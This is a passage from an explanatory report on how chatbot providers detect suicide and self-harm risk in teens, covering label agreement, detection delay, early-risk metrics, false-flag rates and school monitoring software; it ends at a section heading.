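All these accuracy figures are measured against labels that are assumed to be correct. Developers need thousands of labels to train their models, and clinicians' time is expensive, so they increasingly use language models to label the data. Sword Health wrote about 300 scenarios with clinicians' help, had one model play the patient and another the clinician, and used a third to label each of the patient's messages. Byun and colleagues labelled their training posts by majority vote among GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. A classifier trained on such labels also learns the labelling models' mistakes. An older approach starts from real messages. The team behind CMD-1, a detector for the telehealth company Cerebral, began with a random sample of 200,000 patient messages, according to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

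Researchers still rely mainly on clinicians to label test sets, and how well the clinicians agree depends heavily on the material. Statisticians measure agreement on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Nelson and colleagues' two clinicians reached 0.99 on the simulated messages, in which 91% of the crises were explicit. Byun and colleagues' clinicians labeled 60 Reddit posts after two rounds of refining the rules. They reached 1.00 for current active ideation, 0.92 for current passive ideation and 0.81 for current self-harm, but only 0.73 for whether a post showed no crisis. Agreement was 0.41 for current domestic violence and no better than chance for past self-harm and past suicidal thoughts, which probably appeared in too few posts to give a stable figure.

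In Sword Health's test conversations, three psychologists all agreed on 94.4% of messages, but their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.57. More than 96% of the messages were safe, most of them obviously so. The psychologists disagreed mainly about the few messages that might have been risky, which are the ones a detector is meant to find.

OpenAI's figure of 71 to 77% agreement comes from experts rating whether a chatbot's response was desirable, which is a different judgement from whether a teen is in danger. Two clinicians can agree about the danger while disagreeing about what the chatbot should have said. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) also had clinicians rate chatbots' behaviour, in 90 simulated conversations. With a detailed scoring guide, the clinicians reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77, and a language model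 using the same guide matched their consensus at 0.81. A model can evidently apply a clear rule about as consistently as clinicians do, but this consistency doesn't show that the rule is right.

Because the labels contain mistakes, a gap of two or three points between detectors is too small a reason to choose one over another. When Nelson and colleagues' clinicians reviewed the 794 Aegis messages, they changed 55 labels, about half from safe to unsafe and the rest from unsafe to safe. A detector that reproduced the original labels perfectly would have scored 93% against the corrected ones. Byun and colleagues had a psychologist recheck the 131 test posts on which GPT and Claude had disagreed with the original label. This surely removed some errors, but it couldn't catch mistakes that the models shared with the clinicians, so the results may slightly overstate the models' accuracy.

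## Detecting risk that builds over time

Over three weeks, a 16-year-old tells a chatbot that she isn't sleeping, that she has quit the swimming team, that her friends have more fun without her, and that she gave her guitar to a cousin. A detector that judges each message separately could reasonably flag none of them, since plenty of teens sleep badly or quit a team. Together, though, the messages describe someone who is withdrawing, feels like a burden and is giving away things she cares about. A single alarming message can indicate much less risk. A teen who writes "I want to die" after texting the wrong person is probably just embarrassed.

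Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, report that clinicians see a minority of chatbot users drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and that the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* applies this idea to self-injury and adds that a pattern can also be reassuring. A teen who starts by saying that self-harm is the only way to stop her thoughts, and gradually names other things she could try, is moving in a good direction even if several of her messages would trigger a filter. A conversation can also drift from small talk towards methods, which is dangerous even if no single exchange would trigger a filter. The rise in Adam Raine's weekly flags is an example of a dangerous pattern.

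### How systems use earlier messages

The most thorough approach is to reread the whole conversation every time the user writes. The classifier that Areias and colleagues tested does this, so it can interpret the remark about the guitar in light of the one about the friends. But over 100 messages, a detector that rereads everything processes 5,050 messages in total, compared with 100 if it read each message only once.

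Rereading only the most recent messages takes less computation. *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection* (2025), for example, describes a detector that reads posts in windows of ten. A short window may be enough for a crisis that develops in one evening, but the 16-year-old's four remarks could be hundreds of messages apart.

Later messages also help clarify a flagged one. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* describes using a language model to judge whether a flagged phone entry was a genuine and current expression of suicidal thoughts. The researchers gave the model up to 100 entries from the hour before and the hour after. What a teen types next may show that the flagged line was a song lyric. However, a chatbot provider that waits an hour for this context will also detect real risk an hour later.

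A system can also keep a running risk score. Suppose it multiplies the old total by 0.8 after each message and adds the new message's score. Five messages that each score 0.3, too little to flag on their own, bring the total to 0.30, 0.54, 0.73, 0.89 and then 1.01. With a cut-off of 1.0, the fifth message triggers a flag. A single dark joke that scores 0.6 adds only about 0.2 to the total after five harmless messages.

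This method takes little computation, but the total doesn't reflect what the messages were about. A student who spends an evening on an essay about a character's suicide could reach the cut-off just as a depressed teen would. Twenty messages about homework would also erase nearly all of the score from an earlier remark, although the homework doesn't make the remark any less serious. A provider would also need a separate cut-off for single messages, because even one that scored 0.95 would not bring the total to 1.0 on its own.

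Neither method helps much if a teen opens a new chat every day and the system starts afresh each time. The provider then has to carry over information from earlier chats. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes how Sona, a mental health chatbot for adults, does this. When a conversation ends, a language model reads the full transcript, along with up to five summaries of earlier conversations, stored memories and records of previous alerts. The older material can help the model interpret the transcript, but it can't trigger an alert unless the latest conversation also contains evidence of risk.

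That rule prevents the system from alerting clinicians repeatedly about the same earlier remark. It also means that a series of mildly worrying conversations, none with evidence of suicidal thoughts, would never produce an alert. Sona's designers partly cover this gap by instructing the chatbot to ask a direct safety question when several indirect signs occur together, such as hopelessness, withdrawal and giving away possessions. The detector also runs only after the conversation ends, so if a user mentions suicide in the third message and keeps talking for two hours, the alert comes two hours late.

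Storing earlier remarks doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will use them well. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) simulated series of 60 sessions between an assistant with memory and users modelled on the chat histories of 22 adults, with a crisis halfway through each series. In the later sessions, the assistant often recommended next steps before the user was ready, especially when the user's recovery had stalled, and frequently left out follow-up that clinicians expected.

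### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI introduced notes of this kind, called safety summaries, for ChatGPT in May 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as short, factual notes about earlier context that matters for safety. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. It uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern and keeps them separate from the memory that personalises ChatGPT's answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long to take it into account.

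If the system works as intended, a summary of the 16-year-old's remark about her friends could be available when she mentions the guitar in a different chat. ChatGPT could then ask how she is instead of congratulating her on her generosity. This may depend on how long OpenAI keeps the summaries, which the company hasn't specified. If they expired after a week, most of the record of her three-week pattern would be gone before anyone could recognise it.

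OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to make better use of context. It reported that the updates together improved "safe-response performance" by 50% in simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm. In tests that spanned several conversations, performance improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The 50% gain probably came more from the training than from the summaries, since the model can already read earlier messages within a single conversation.

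The percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A 50% improvement could mean that ChatGPT went from giving the intended response in 40% of tests to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, it could have gone from 30% to 80%. These outcomes would leave very different numbers of teens with a bad answer. Because no rate can exceed 100%, ChatGPT must have previously given the intended response in at most two thirds of the long conversations, or at most half if the gain is in percentage points. OpenAI chose difficult cases for these tests, so the failure rate in ordinary use was surely lower.

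The results also concern ChatGPT's replies, so they don't show whether the system now flags more teens for human review or flags them sooner. They don't separate teens from adults either. OpenAI checked for side effects by comparing everyday chats with and without the summaries, and users had no meaningful preference. The summaries are most likely to worsen conversations that are sad but safe, such as one with a teen who made a suicidal remark a month ago and is now grieving for a grandparent, but OpenAI published no separate result for these.

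The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality in more than 4,000 evaluations. Factual errors in a summary can affect later conversations. If a summary attributes a friend's suicide attempt to the user, ChatGPT may treat an innocent question as a warning sign until the summary expires. An average of 4.34 could reflect many minor errors or a few serious ones.

### How late the first flag comes

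Areias and colleagues measured detection delay directly. They used a language model to simulate 200 patients, most of them adults, with stories taken from real Reddit posts, while GPT-5-chat or Qwen3.5-27B replied. This produced 662 transcripts with 9,348 turns. At least three of five licensed psychologists read each conversation and marked the turns that showed risk calling for action. A turn counted as risky if at least one of them marked it.

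The researchers then compared these labels with the output of their two-stage detector in the 400 transcripts where it had been running. It flagged 92% of the unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones. For self-harm alone, it flagged 91% and raised no false alarms. But it flagged only 57% of the individual turns that a psychologist had marked. The table shows when it first flagged each of the 264 unsafe conversations.

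| First flag | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before any psychologist saw risk | 5 | 1.9% |
| On the same turn as the first psychologist | 146 | 55.3% |
| One turn later | 37 | 14.0% |
| Two or more turns later | 55 | 20.8% |
| Never | 21 | 8.0% |

The detector was therefore late in about a third of the unsafe conversations. A one-turn delay is too long when the chatbot should refuse a request about methods, but it makes no practical difference to a parent alert that a human reviewer must approve first.

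The psychologists didn't always agree on when risk began either. At least two of them saw risk in 426 of the 662 conversations. They placed its start on the same turn in 61.3% of those, one turn apart in 13.4%, and further apart in 25.4%. In another 73 conversations, only one psychologist saw any risk.

By this standard, the detector did better than the table suggests. Excluding the 21 conversations it never flagged, it flagged risk at the same turn as the first psychologist to notice it 60% of the time, which is almost exactly how often the psychologists matched one another. The comparison was also strict. The researchers measured lateness from that first psychologist, so a detector that performed like a typical panel member would often have counted as late. Still, a teen benefits when risk is caught as early as possible, and the detector was rarely quicker than the first psychologist.

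Even with the transcript in front of them, trained psychologists did not agree closely enough to establish that a provider should have acted on message 14 instead of message 16. A more reasonable test is whether the flag came within the range of turns where competent clinicians would have started to worry. But this uncertainty doesn't justify every delay. In these short conversations, the psychologists typically disagreed by a turn or two, whereas Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI failed to act for weeks.

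### Early hints and explicit disclosures

People disagree about when risk starts partly because a vague hint and an open disclosure could each count as the start. Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*, label the two separately. They had GPT-5 turn Reddit posts into 600 dialogues of about 15 turns each, in which someone talks to a listener such as a friend, teacher or therapist. Four mental health professionals then marked an "alert" at the earliest ambiguous sign of a crisis and a "confirm" at the turn where its type became explicit. The crises included abuse and sexual violence as well as suicidal thoughts and self-harm.

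The researchers scored models with F1, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and is high only when both are high. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored 70.11 out of 100 when it only had to identify which labels belonged somewhere in the dialogue, and 56.85 when it also had to find the right turn. Areias and colleagues also found that it is easier to recognise that a conversation contains risk than to recognise where the risk begins.

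Ambiguous hints were the hardest to catch. Gemini 3 Flash missed 99 of the 237 alerts and immediately labeled another 58 as a specific type of crisis. The score counts both as errors, but they would have very different effects in a chatbot. If a system labels a vague remark as passive suicidal ideation and asks about it, the teen still gets the right response even though the label is slightly wrong, whereas a missed hint gets no response.

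Recognizing some hints requires understanding what people leave unsaid. In one dialogue, a user announced being 100 days "clean", which implies an earlier crisis, but all six models the researchers compared missed its significance. Training on dialogues helped a smaller open model detect early signs, raising its turn-level score from 43.75 to 51.31.

The labels also show how often early action is possible. Of the 226 dialogues with an alert, 203 also contained an explicit crisis, so responding to the alert would usually have been justified. That share would be much lower among ordinary chats, because these dialogues came from posts about serious problems. Of the 417 dialogues with an explicit disclosure, 214 contained no alert, so in about half of them clinicians reading closely found no earlier warning. However good a detector becomes, some teens will give no warning before they mention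 suicide explicitly, and the system can only respond quickly to that message.

Detectors do very well once risk is explicit. Glasner and colleagues ran Sona's detector, which uses the newer Claude Opus 4.7, on part of the same set of dialogues. It flagged all 58 with current active suicidal ideation and only two of 309 with no ongoing crisis or hint of one. But the researchers left out the ambiguous dialogues and gave the detector each transcript in full, so they did not test whether it can identify when to act during a conversation.

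A score averaged over a whole conversation can hide a slow response at the start. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) used an automated judge to score each reply from three OpenAI models in scripted conversations. Across all 14 scripts, the older GPT-4o averaged 8.41 out of 10 for recognising and responding to a crisis. In the script about a minor who self-harms, it scored only 3.6 during the early turns, when the minor disclosed the problem. GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8 in those turns. The test was small, with only five runs of the script per model, but a prompt response matters most in the early turns.

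### Whether detectors get worse in long conversations

A detector that can read the whole conversation may still fail to recognize suicidal ideation in it. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, tested this by inserting 400 statements, some of them suicidal, at different points in five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones. They asked 49 language models and eight clinicians whether each statement expressed suicidal ideation.

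The models' F1 fell in every model family as the preceding conversation grew from zero to 200 turns, although larger and newer models declined less. The clinicians averaged 0.86 at both lengths, but eight of the nine proprietary models still outperformed them at 200 turns.

Areias and colleagues found that detection did not decline as conversations got longer. Their detector caught 87% of self-harm conversations of up to ten turns, 91% of those with 11 to 18 turns, and all of those with 19 or more. But the longest group had only 47 transcripts, which the researchers acknowledge is too few to support a firm conclusion. They also excluded conversations of 50 turns or more, so their result covers only the shorter conversations in the range that Kalinich and colleagues examined. Teens who chat as heavily as Adam Raine did can have far longer conversations.

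The two teams also gave their detectors different tasks. In the simulated patients' conversations, the risk was part of the story, and earlier turns could help the detector recognise it. Kalinich and colleagues inserted isolated statements, so the surrounding conversation was mostly a distraction. Both situations occur in practice, since a teen may become more desperate over an evening or may make one suicidal remark in the middle of a long, unrelated role-play.

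The decline depended on what the earlier conversation contained, not just its length. When Kalinich and colleagues extended the test to as many as 1,500 turns with twelve of the best models, accuracy fell most in transcripts designed to mislead them. Repeating the instructions restored a median of 89% of the lost accuracy in the therapy transcripts, but only 38% in the misleading ones.

One inexpensive precaution is therefore to run the detector separately from the chatbot and give it fresh instructions with every message, so that a long conversation is less likely to bury them. Areias and colleagues' detector is separate in this way, which may be another reason its performance held up. A separate problem is that the chatbot's own replies can also deteriorate over a long chat.

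### Putting a number on lateness

Sensitivity doesn't account for time, so a detector gets the same credit for flagging a suicidal teen on the second message as on the two-hundredth. Researchers at eRisk, a series of workshops begun in 2017 on detecting mental health risks online, use a measure that penalises delay. In a typical task, a system reads a person's posts in order and decides after each batch whether to raise an alert, which it can't take back. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes the series as a benchmark for both detection methods and the measures used to evaluate them.

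The measure is the early risk detection error, or ERDE. It assigns a cost to each person and averages these costs, so lower is better. Missing someone at risk costs 1, and correctly staying silent costs nothing. A false alarm has a small fixed cost, which *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (2026) gives as 0.1296 for that year's depression task. The cost of a correct alert depends on how many messages the system has read:

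delay cost = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o))

Here k is the number of messages read before the alert, and o is the number the organisers will tolerate. The penalty for an alert at exactly o messages is 0.5. It is less than 0.01 five messages earlier and more than 0.99 five messages later, so the formula works almost like a deadline.

Suppose two detectors monitor 100 teens, ten of whom are at risk. Each detector catches nine of the ten. The faster one raises its alerts at message 3 but also flags nine of the 90 safe teens. The slower one raises its alerts at message 8 and flags only one safe teen. The calculation below uses a penalty of 0.13 for each false alarm and a tolerance of five messages.

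- **Quick detector:** each correct alert costs 1 − 1/(1 + e^(3 − 5)), or about 0.12. The nine alerts cost 1.07, the missed teen 1, and the nine false alarms 1.17. The total is 3.24, and dividing by 100 gives an ERDE of 0.032.
- **Careful detector:** each correct alert costs 1 − 1/(1 + e^(8 − 5)), or about 0.95. The nine alerts cost 8.57, the missed teen 1, and the false alarm 0.13. The total is 9.70, which gives an ERDE of 0.097.

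The quick detector scores much better. With a tolerance of 50 messages, however, delay has no noticeable effect on either score, and only misses and false alarms count. The quick detector then scores 0.022 and the careful one 0.011, which makes the careful one better. The choice of o therefore determines which detector ranks higher, and it should depend on the intervention. A tolerance of 50 messages might be acceptable for a suggestion to see a counsellor, but not for an emergency call.

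ERDE can also guide training. *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection* adds ERDE's delay penalty to the error that a model is trained to minimise, so the model learns to detect risk early as well as accurately.

The measure has serious flaws for chatbots. It counts from a person's first message, not from the first sign of risk. If a teen uses ChatGPT for 200 homework questions before saying anything worrying, a detector that flags the worrying message at once still receives the full penalty. Counting from the first sign would be fairer, but the score would then depend on when risk began, and the psychologists often couldn't agree on that. With a tolerance of five messages, moving the starting point by a single message can raise the penalty for an alert from 0.27 to 0.50.

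ERDE also scores an alert well past the deadline as no better than a missed case. That makes little sense for suicide, where a late alert can still save a life. A provider would learn more from two separate figures: the share of dangerous conversations it ever flagged, and the distribution of delays among the flagged ones. It should report the longest delays as well as the median, which can stay low even if the system took a month to notice one teen.

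From 2019 to 2021, the organisers set a self-harm task using Reddit posts. The participating systems predate current language models, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. More recent editions have focused on other conditions, including depression, gambling and eating disorders. The 2026 workshop added a task in which systems look for depression through conversation.

Another difficulty is that ERDE treats people as either at risk or not. In the gambling data from *MentalRiskES 2025*, a related competition in Spanish, everyone already carried some risk. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) suggests that this may be why most teams did badly on the early-detection scores. The task had become recognising when someone crosses a critical threshold. Providers have the same problem with teens who talk to a chatbot about depression for months.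 These teens are already known to be at some risk, and the system has to detect the week in which passive thoughts turn into intent.

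## How many flags are false and how many cases are missed

When dangerous conversations are rare, even a good detector will raise mostly false flags. The share of flags that are false depends mainly on how often it flags harmless conversations, because there are so many of them.

### From sensitivity and specificity to the share of correct flags

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly risky. It can be worked out from the detector's sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate:

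positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The top of the fraction is the share of all users whom the detector flags correctly. The bottom adds those it flags by mistake.

Suppose a provider checks one million users over a week, using a detector with the sensitivity of 0.92 and specificity of 0.85 that Areias and colleagues measured. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that explicitly suggest suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, 1,500 of the million users are at risk. The detector flags 1,380 of them and misses 120. It also flags 15% of the other 998,500 users, or about 149,800 people. Fewer than 1% of its flags are correct, so a reviewer would have to read about 110 flagged cases to find one user at risk.

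If the specificity were 0.999, the detector would wrongly flag only about 1,000 people, and 58% of its flags would be correct. The table shows how quickly these figures shift as specificity changes and sensitivity stays at 0.92.

| Specificity | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,380 | 149,800 | 0.9% |
| 0.98 | 1,380 | 20,000 | 6.5% |
| 0.99 | 1,380 | 10,000 | 12% |
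| 0.999 | 1,380 | 1,000 | 58% |
| 0.9999 | 1,380 | 100 | 93% |

Better sensitivity would barely reduce the share of flags that are false. If a detector caught all 1,500 users at risk but kept a specificity of 0.85, only 1% of its flags would be correct.

These inputs are illustrative because OpenAI's estimate covers users of all ages, and Areias and colleagues tested simulated conversations, some of which involved threats to other people. If teens were three times as likely as the average user to write about planning or intent, the share of flags that are correct would rise from 0.9% to 2.7% at the lower specificity and from 58% to 81% at the higher one.

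OpenAI wrote that "to get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives," where recall means sensitivity. The company compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A doctor can often confirm or rule out the disease with a second, better test, but the closest equivalent for suicidal intent is asking the person, who may not answer truthfully.

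### Why published test results look so much better

In the test by Areias and colleagues, 92% of the detector's flags were correct, compared with less than 1% in the calculation above. The test figure is higher because 264 of the 400 conversations were unsafe, which left few safe ones to flag by mistake.

For self-harm alone, the detector raised no false alarms in that test, giving a measured specificity of 1. But the test contained fewer than 400 conversations without self-harm, too few to rule out a false alarm rate of one in 200. That rate would produce about 5,000 false flags per million users. To show with 95% confidence that specificity is at least 0.999, a developer would need to run the detector on about 3,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

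Whether specificity is measured per user or per message also matters. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 and its errors are independent, a teen who sends 100 harmless messages in a week has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag. To keep that weekly chance down to one in 1,000, the detector could wrongly flag only about one message in 100,000. Teens who use a chatbot heavily will therefore get more false flags than others, even if they are no more distressed.

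Some teens who are falsely flagged are still struggling, though. A teen who wishes she were dead but has no plan is a false flag by OpenAI's standard, but she would still benefit if the chatbot asked how she was. If a provider counted passive ideation like hers as risk, the base rate and the share of correct flags would both be higher with the same detector.

### Detecting suicidal thoughts and predicting an attempt

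In all these figures, a flag is correct if the user really expressed suicidal planning or intent, whatever happened afterwards. Predicting that someone will attempt suicide is a different and much harder task. For example, if a teen writes that she intends to kill herself and means it, flagging her is correct even if she never makes an attempt, although a prediction that she would make one would be wrong.

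*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) pooled 365 studies from the previous 50 years and found that predictions of suicide attempts were only slightly better than chance and hadn't improved over that time. Few of the studies had combined several risk factors, so Franklin and colleagues suggested turning to machine learning.

In *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), Belsher and colleagues reviewed 64 models covering more than 14 million people. Most had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80. But when they predicted a death by suicide, most were right no more than 1% of the time.

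*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent review, combined 53 studies with 35 million records. In studies that followed people over time, the algorithms caught 45% of those who died by suicide and 46% of those who went to hospital for self-harm, so they classed more than half of each group as low risk. For each outcome, they wrongly flagged 5% of the people who did not have it. Most people in these studies were already patients, and among them 6% of the predictions of suicide and 17% of the predictions of self-harm were correct. The review concluded that the algorithms did no better than older questionnaires and were not accurate enough for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

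Study design made a large difference to the results. Sensitivity for self-harm was 82% in studies that compared people who had harmed themselves with a chosen group who hadn't, often in equal numbers, but 46% in studies that followed a group over time. Developers who test chatbot detectors on sets that are half crisis messages should expect a similar drop in performance on real traffic.

Spittal and colleagues also calculated how often flags would be correct in the general population, where about 0.01% of people die by suicide in a year. The algorithms were typically six to ten times as likely to flag people who later died by suicide or harmed themselves as to flag others. At ten times, one flag in 1,000 would correctly predict a suicide. For half of the flags to be correct, the algorithms would have to be about 10,000 times as likely to flag people who later died by suicide as to flag others.

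*Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) pooled 42 studies of 1.4 million people aged 11 to 20 and found a sensitivity of 0.80 for suicide attempts. But only five of the studies tested a model on data from elsewhere. Nine measured the risk factors and the behaviour at the same time, so their models may have identified teens who had already made an attempt, which is easier than predicting a future attempt.

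Larger studies of young patients are less encouraging. Spittal and colleagues list a model for Americans aged 13 to 17 who had visited mental health clinics. It flagged 26.5% of those who harmed themselves or died by suicide in the next 90 days, and 7.2% of its flags were correct. According to *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents*, a model for patients aged 10 to 18 identified 53 to 62% of those who later attempted suicide, at 90% specificity.

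As the formula implies, a smaller share of flags are false when the base rate is higher. The study *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification* followed 602 depressed patients in China aged 15 to 24, of whom 5% attempted suicide within 30 days. Among the 10% of patients the model ranked as highest risk, 20% made an attempt, compared with 3.6% of the others. That would be useful in a clinic, but the study had only 30 attempts, and a chatbot's users are not all depressed patients.

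Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. They reviewed 167 models and identified five that performed well on new data. They argue for such models on the grounds that mental health services must ration care somehow and currently rely on clinicians' subjective judgement. But they also found that only 8% of the models had ever been tested on new data, and that every study that developed a model was at high risk of bias.

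The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. A model can help a clinic decide which patients to call first, even though most of the top-ranked 5% would never have attempted suicide. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, the 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores accounted for 43% of later attempts, yet only 5.4% of the patients in that group made an attempt within 90 days. It would be reasonable to make a follow-up call to every patient in that group, but not to send the police.

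### Why predicting tonight is harder than predicting this year

Whether to call emergency services depends on what may happen within hours. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) calculates how the time window affects prediction for patients recently discharged from psychiatric hospitals, one of the groups at highest risk. With an assumed sensitivity of 56% and specificity of 79%, there would be about 77 false predictions of suicide for every correct one over a year, 220 over a month, 660 over a week and about 4,600 over a day. The assessment flags the same number of people in each case, but fewer of them die by suicide in a shorter window.

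Even frequent suicidal thoughts are a poor predictor of whether a particular person will die by suicide. Teismann and colleagues cite a study that followed more than 80,000 people for four years. Those who reported thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day were ten times as likely to die by suicide as those who reported none, but 99.7% of the people with near-daily thoughts did not.

These findings come mostly from health records and questionnaires. A model that read a teen's chats might predict somewhat better, because chats could contain more recent and detailed information, but the base rate would be just as low.

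However, a provider can justify responding without predicting a suicide attempt. Teismann and colleagues describe an alternative in which the clinician assesses how severe a person's suicidal thoughts and behaviour are now, including their intent, their planning and how close they are to acting. The clinician acts because the present state is serious enough, much as a doctor investigates chest pain without knowing whether the patient will have a heart attack. Chatbot providers should use their detectors the same way. A flag can support the claim that a teen wrote about wanting to die and having a plan, but not that the teen will probably attempt suicide. Alerts to parents should make this distinction clear.

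### Alerts from school monitoring software

For years, American schools have checked students' writing for signs of self-harm. Companies such as Gaggle, GoGuardian and Lightspeed sell software that scans what students write on school accounts and devices and alerts staff to anything worrying. *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reports that about 1,500 school districts use Gaggle. Reason's *Does spying on laptops really prevent high school suicides* (2024) cites a New York Times investigation that found almost half of American schoolchildren are monitored for self-harm or suicide risk.

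The companies don't publish their false alarm rates, so the best figures come from districts that keep their own records. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that one in Lawrence, Kansas, received more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

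A third of the alerts were justified, far more than the 1% in the calculation above, but the two figures measure different things. Gaggle also looks for violence, nudity and other problems, which together are more common than suicidal intent. And an alert counted as justified if officials thought it raised any real issue, not only if a student was in danger.

Alert counts are also hard to compare between districts. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of enrolment, in a single year, according to The Lewiston Tribune (2025). At one arts school it flagged about one in four. Polk County, Florida, has over 100,000 students, but Lurye reports that its safety program got fewer than 500 alerts from Gaggle in four years. Per student and year, Vancouver's rate was roughly 80 times as high. The two districts probably use different settings, or Polk County's safety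 program receives only the most serious alerts, because students' distress surely doesn't differ that much between them. A count of alerts is therefore hard to interpret unless the district explains what triggers one.

Lurye reports that the Polk County alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under a state law for people who may endanger themselves or others. This suggests that officials took many of the alerts seriously, but a forced examination doesn't prove that the student was in danger. We also can't tell from this figure how many of the other students needed help and received some in a gentler way.

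There are also reports of alerts that helped. Officials in Lawrence say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*, published in The Pitch, describes a close call in Neosho, Missouri, that changed a school employee's mind about how effective GoGuardian's software could be. Even a false alarm can help. A counsellor in Vancouver told The Lewiston Tribune that alerts give her a reason to meet students she doesn't know yet.

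These accounts make it plausible that monitoring has saved lives, but we can't tell from them how often, because nobody knows what would have happened without the alerts. The Lewiston Tribune found no independent research showing that the software measurably lowers student suicide. Researchers who interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others wrote in Time that there is little hard evidence of its accuracy beyond anecdotes. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies and also noted that there is little research on whether the products help students. Only six of the companies reported having people review the automated alerts.

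*Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* is one of the few studies to use data from such a system. The data came from Bark, whose software covers more than five million children. The study looks at which online risk factors come before suicide-related behaviour, not whether an alert prevents it.

A state could run a controlled study by introducing the software in randomly chosen districts first and in the rest two years later, then comparing hospital visits for self-harm. The study would need many districts, since deaths and even hospital visits are rare in any one of them. Chatbot providers could run such a study more easily than schools, because they have far more users and can introduce a new alert for some before others.

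### Counting the cases a detector misses

False alarms are fairly easy to count because a reviewer can read each flagged conversation and see that it was, for example, about a novel. Missed cases are harder to count because they are among the conversations nobody has read. In the calculation with a specificity of 0.999, the detector leaves about 997,600 users unflagged, and 120 of them are at risk. A reviewer picking unflagged users at random would have to check about 8,300, on average, to find one at risk.

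A detector can miss a case because it fails to recognise what a teen wrote, or because the teen never wrote anything about suicide. Published sensitivities cover only the first kind of miss. Teismann and colleagues report that about 50 to 60% of suicidal people don't tell others they are suicidal, and that 11 to 17% of people who attempted suicide said they had no suicidal thoughts or plan beforehand. If half of suicidal teens said nothing about it to their chatbot, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.92 would identify only 46% of all suicidal teens. One half is a guess, since teens may tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a person.

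Providers can't reliably count false flags and missed cases from deaths and attempts, because they rarely learn what happened to a user. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations only because they searched his devices. Families who don't search, or who can't unlock the phone, won't report a missed case. A correct flag can also look false if the alert leads a parent to get help and the teen never makes an attempt, since the records will show a warning but no attempt.

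A cheaper method is to run a second detector on the same conversations. Suppose one detector finds 100 users at risk, another finds 80, and 60 of these are the same people. The second detector has found 60% of the first one's cases. If it finds the same share of all cases, its 80 users are 60% of the total, which is about 133. The two detectors have found 120 between them, so both have missed about 13. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It works only if the detectors make independent mistakes. Two language models trained on similar text probably miss many of the same indirect remarks, which would make the true number of missed cases higher than the estimate.

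The most reliable way to estimate missed cases is to have clinicians read a random sample of unflagged conversations, but this takes a lot of reading. Suppose they check 30,000 unflagged users from the example and find four at risk. Across all unflagged users, that suggests about 133 missed cases and a sensitivity of 91%. Because four is a small number, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 97%. A provider can get a more precise estimate from the same amount of reading by sampling more heavily among users who scored just below the cut-off, where missed cases are more likely, and then adjusting for the uneven sampling. It must still read some conversations with very low scores, because Adam Raine's last photograph scored 0%.

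Such checks also reduce privacy, since clinicians would read the conversations of thousands of teens who gave no cause for concern. Removing names from the conversations and screening them with a language model first would reduce the intrusion, but the model would again miss some of the cases the check is meant to find.

### What a provider would have to publish

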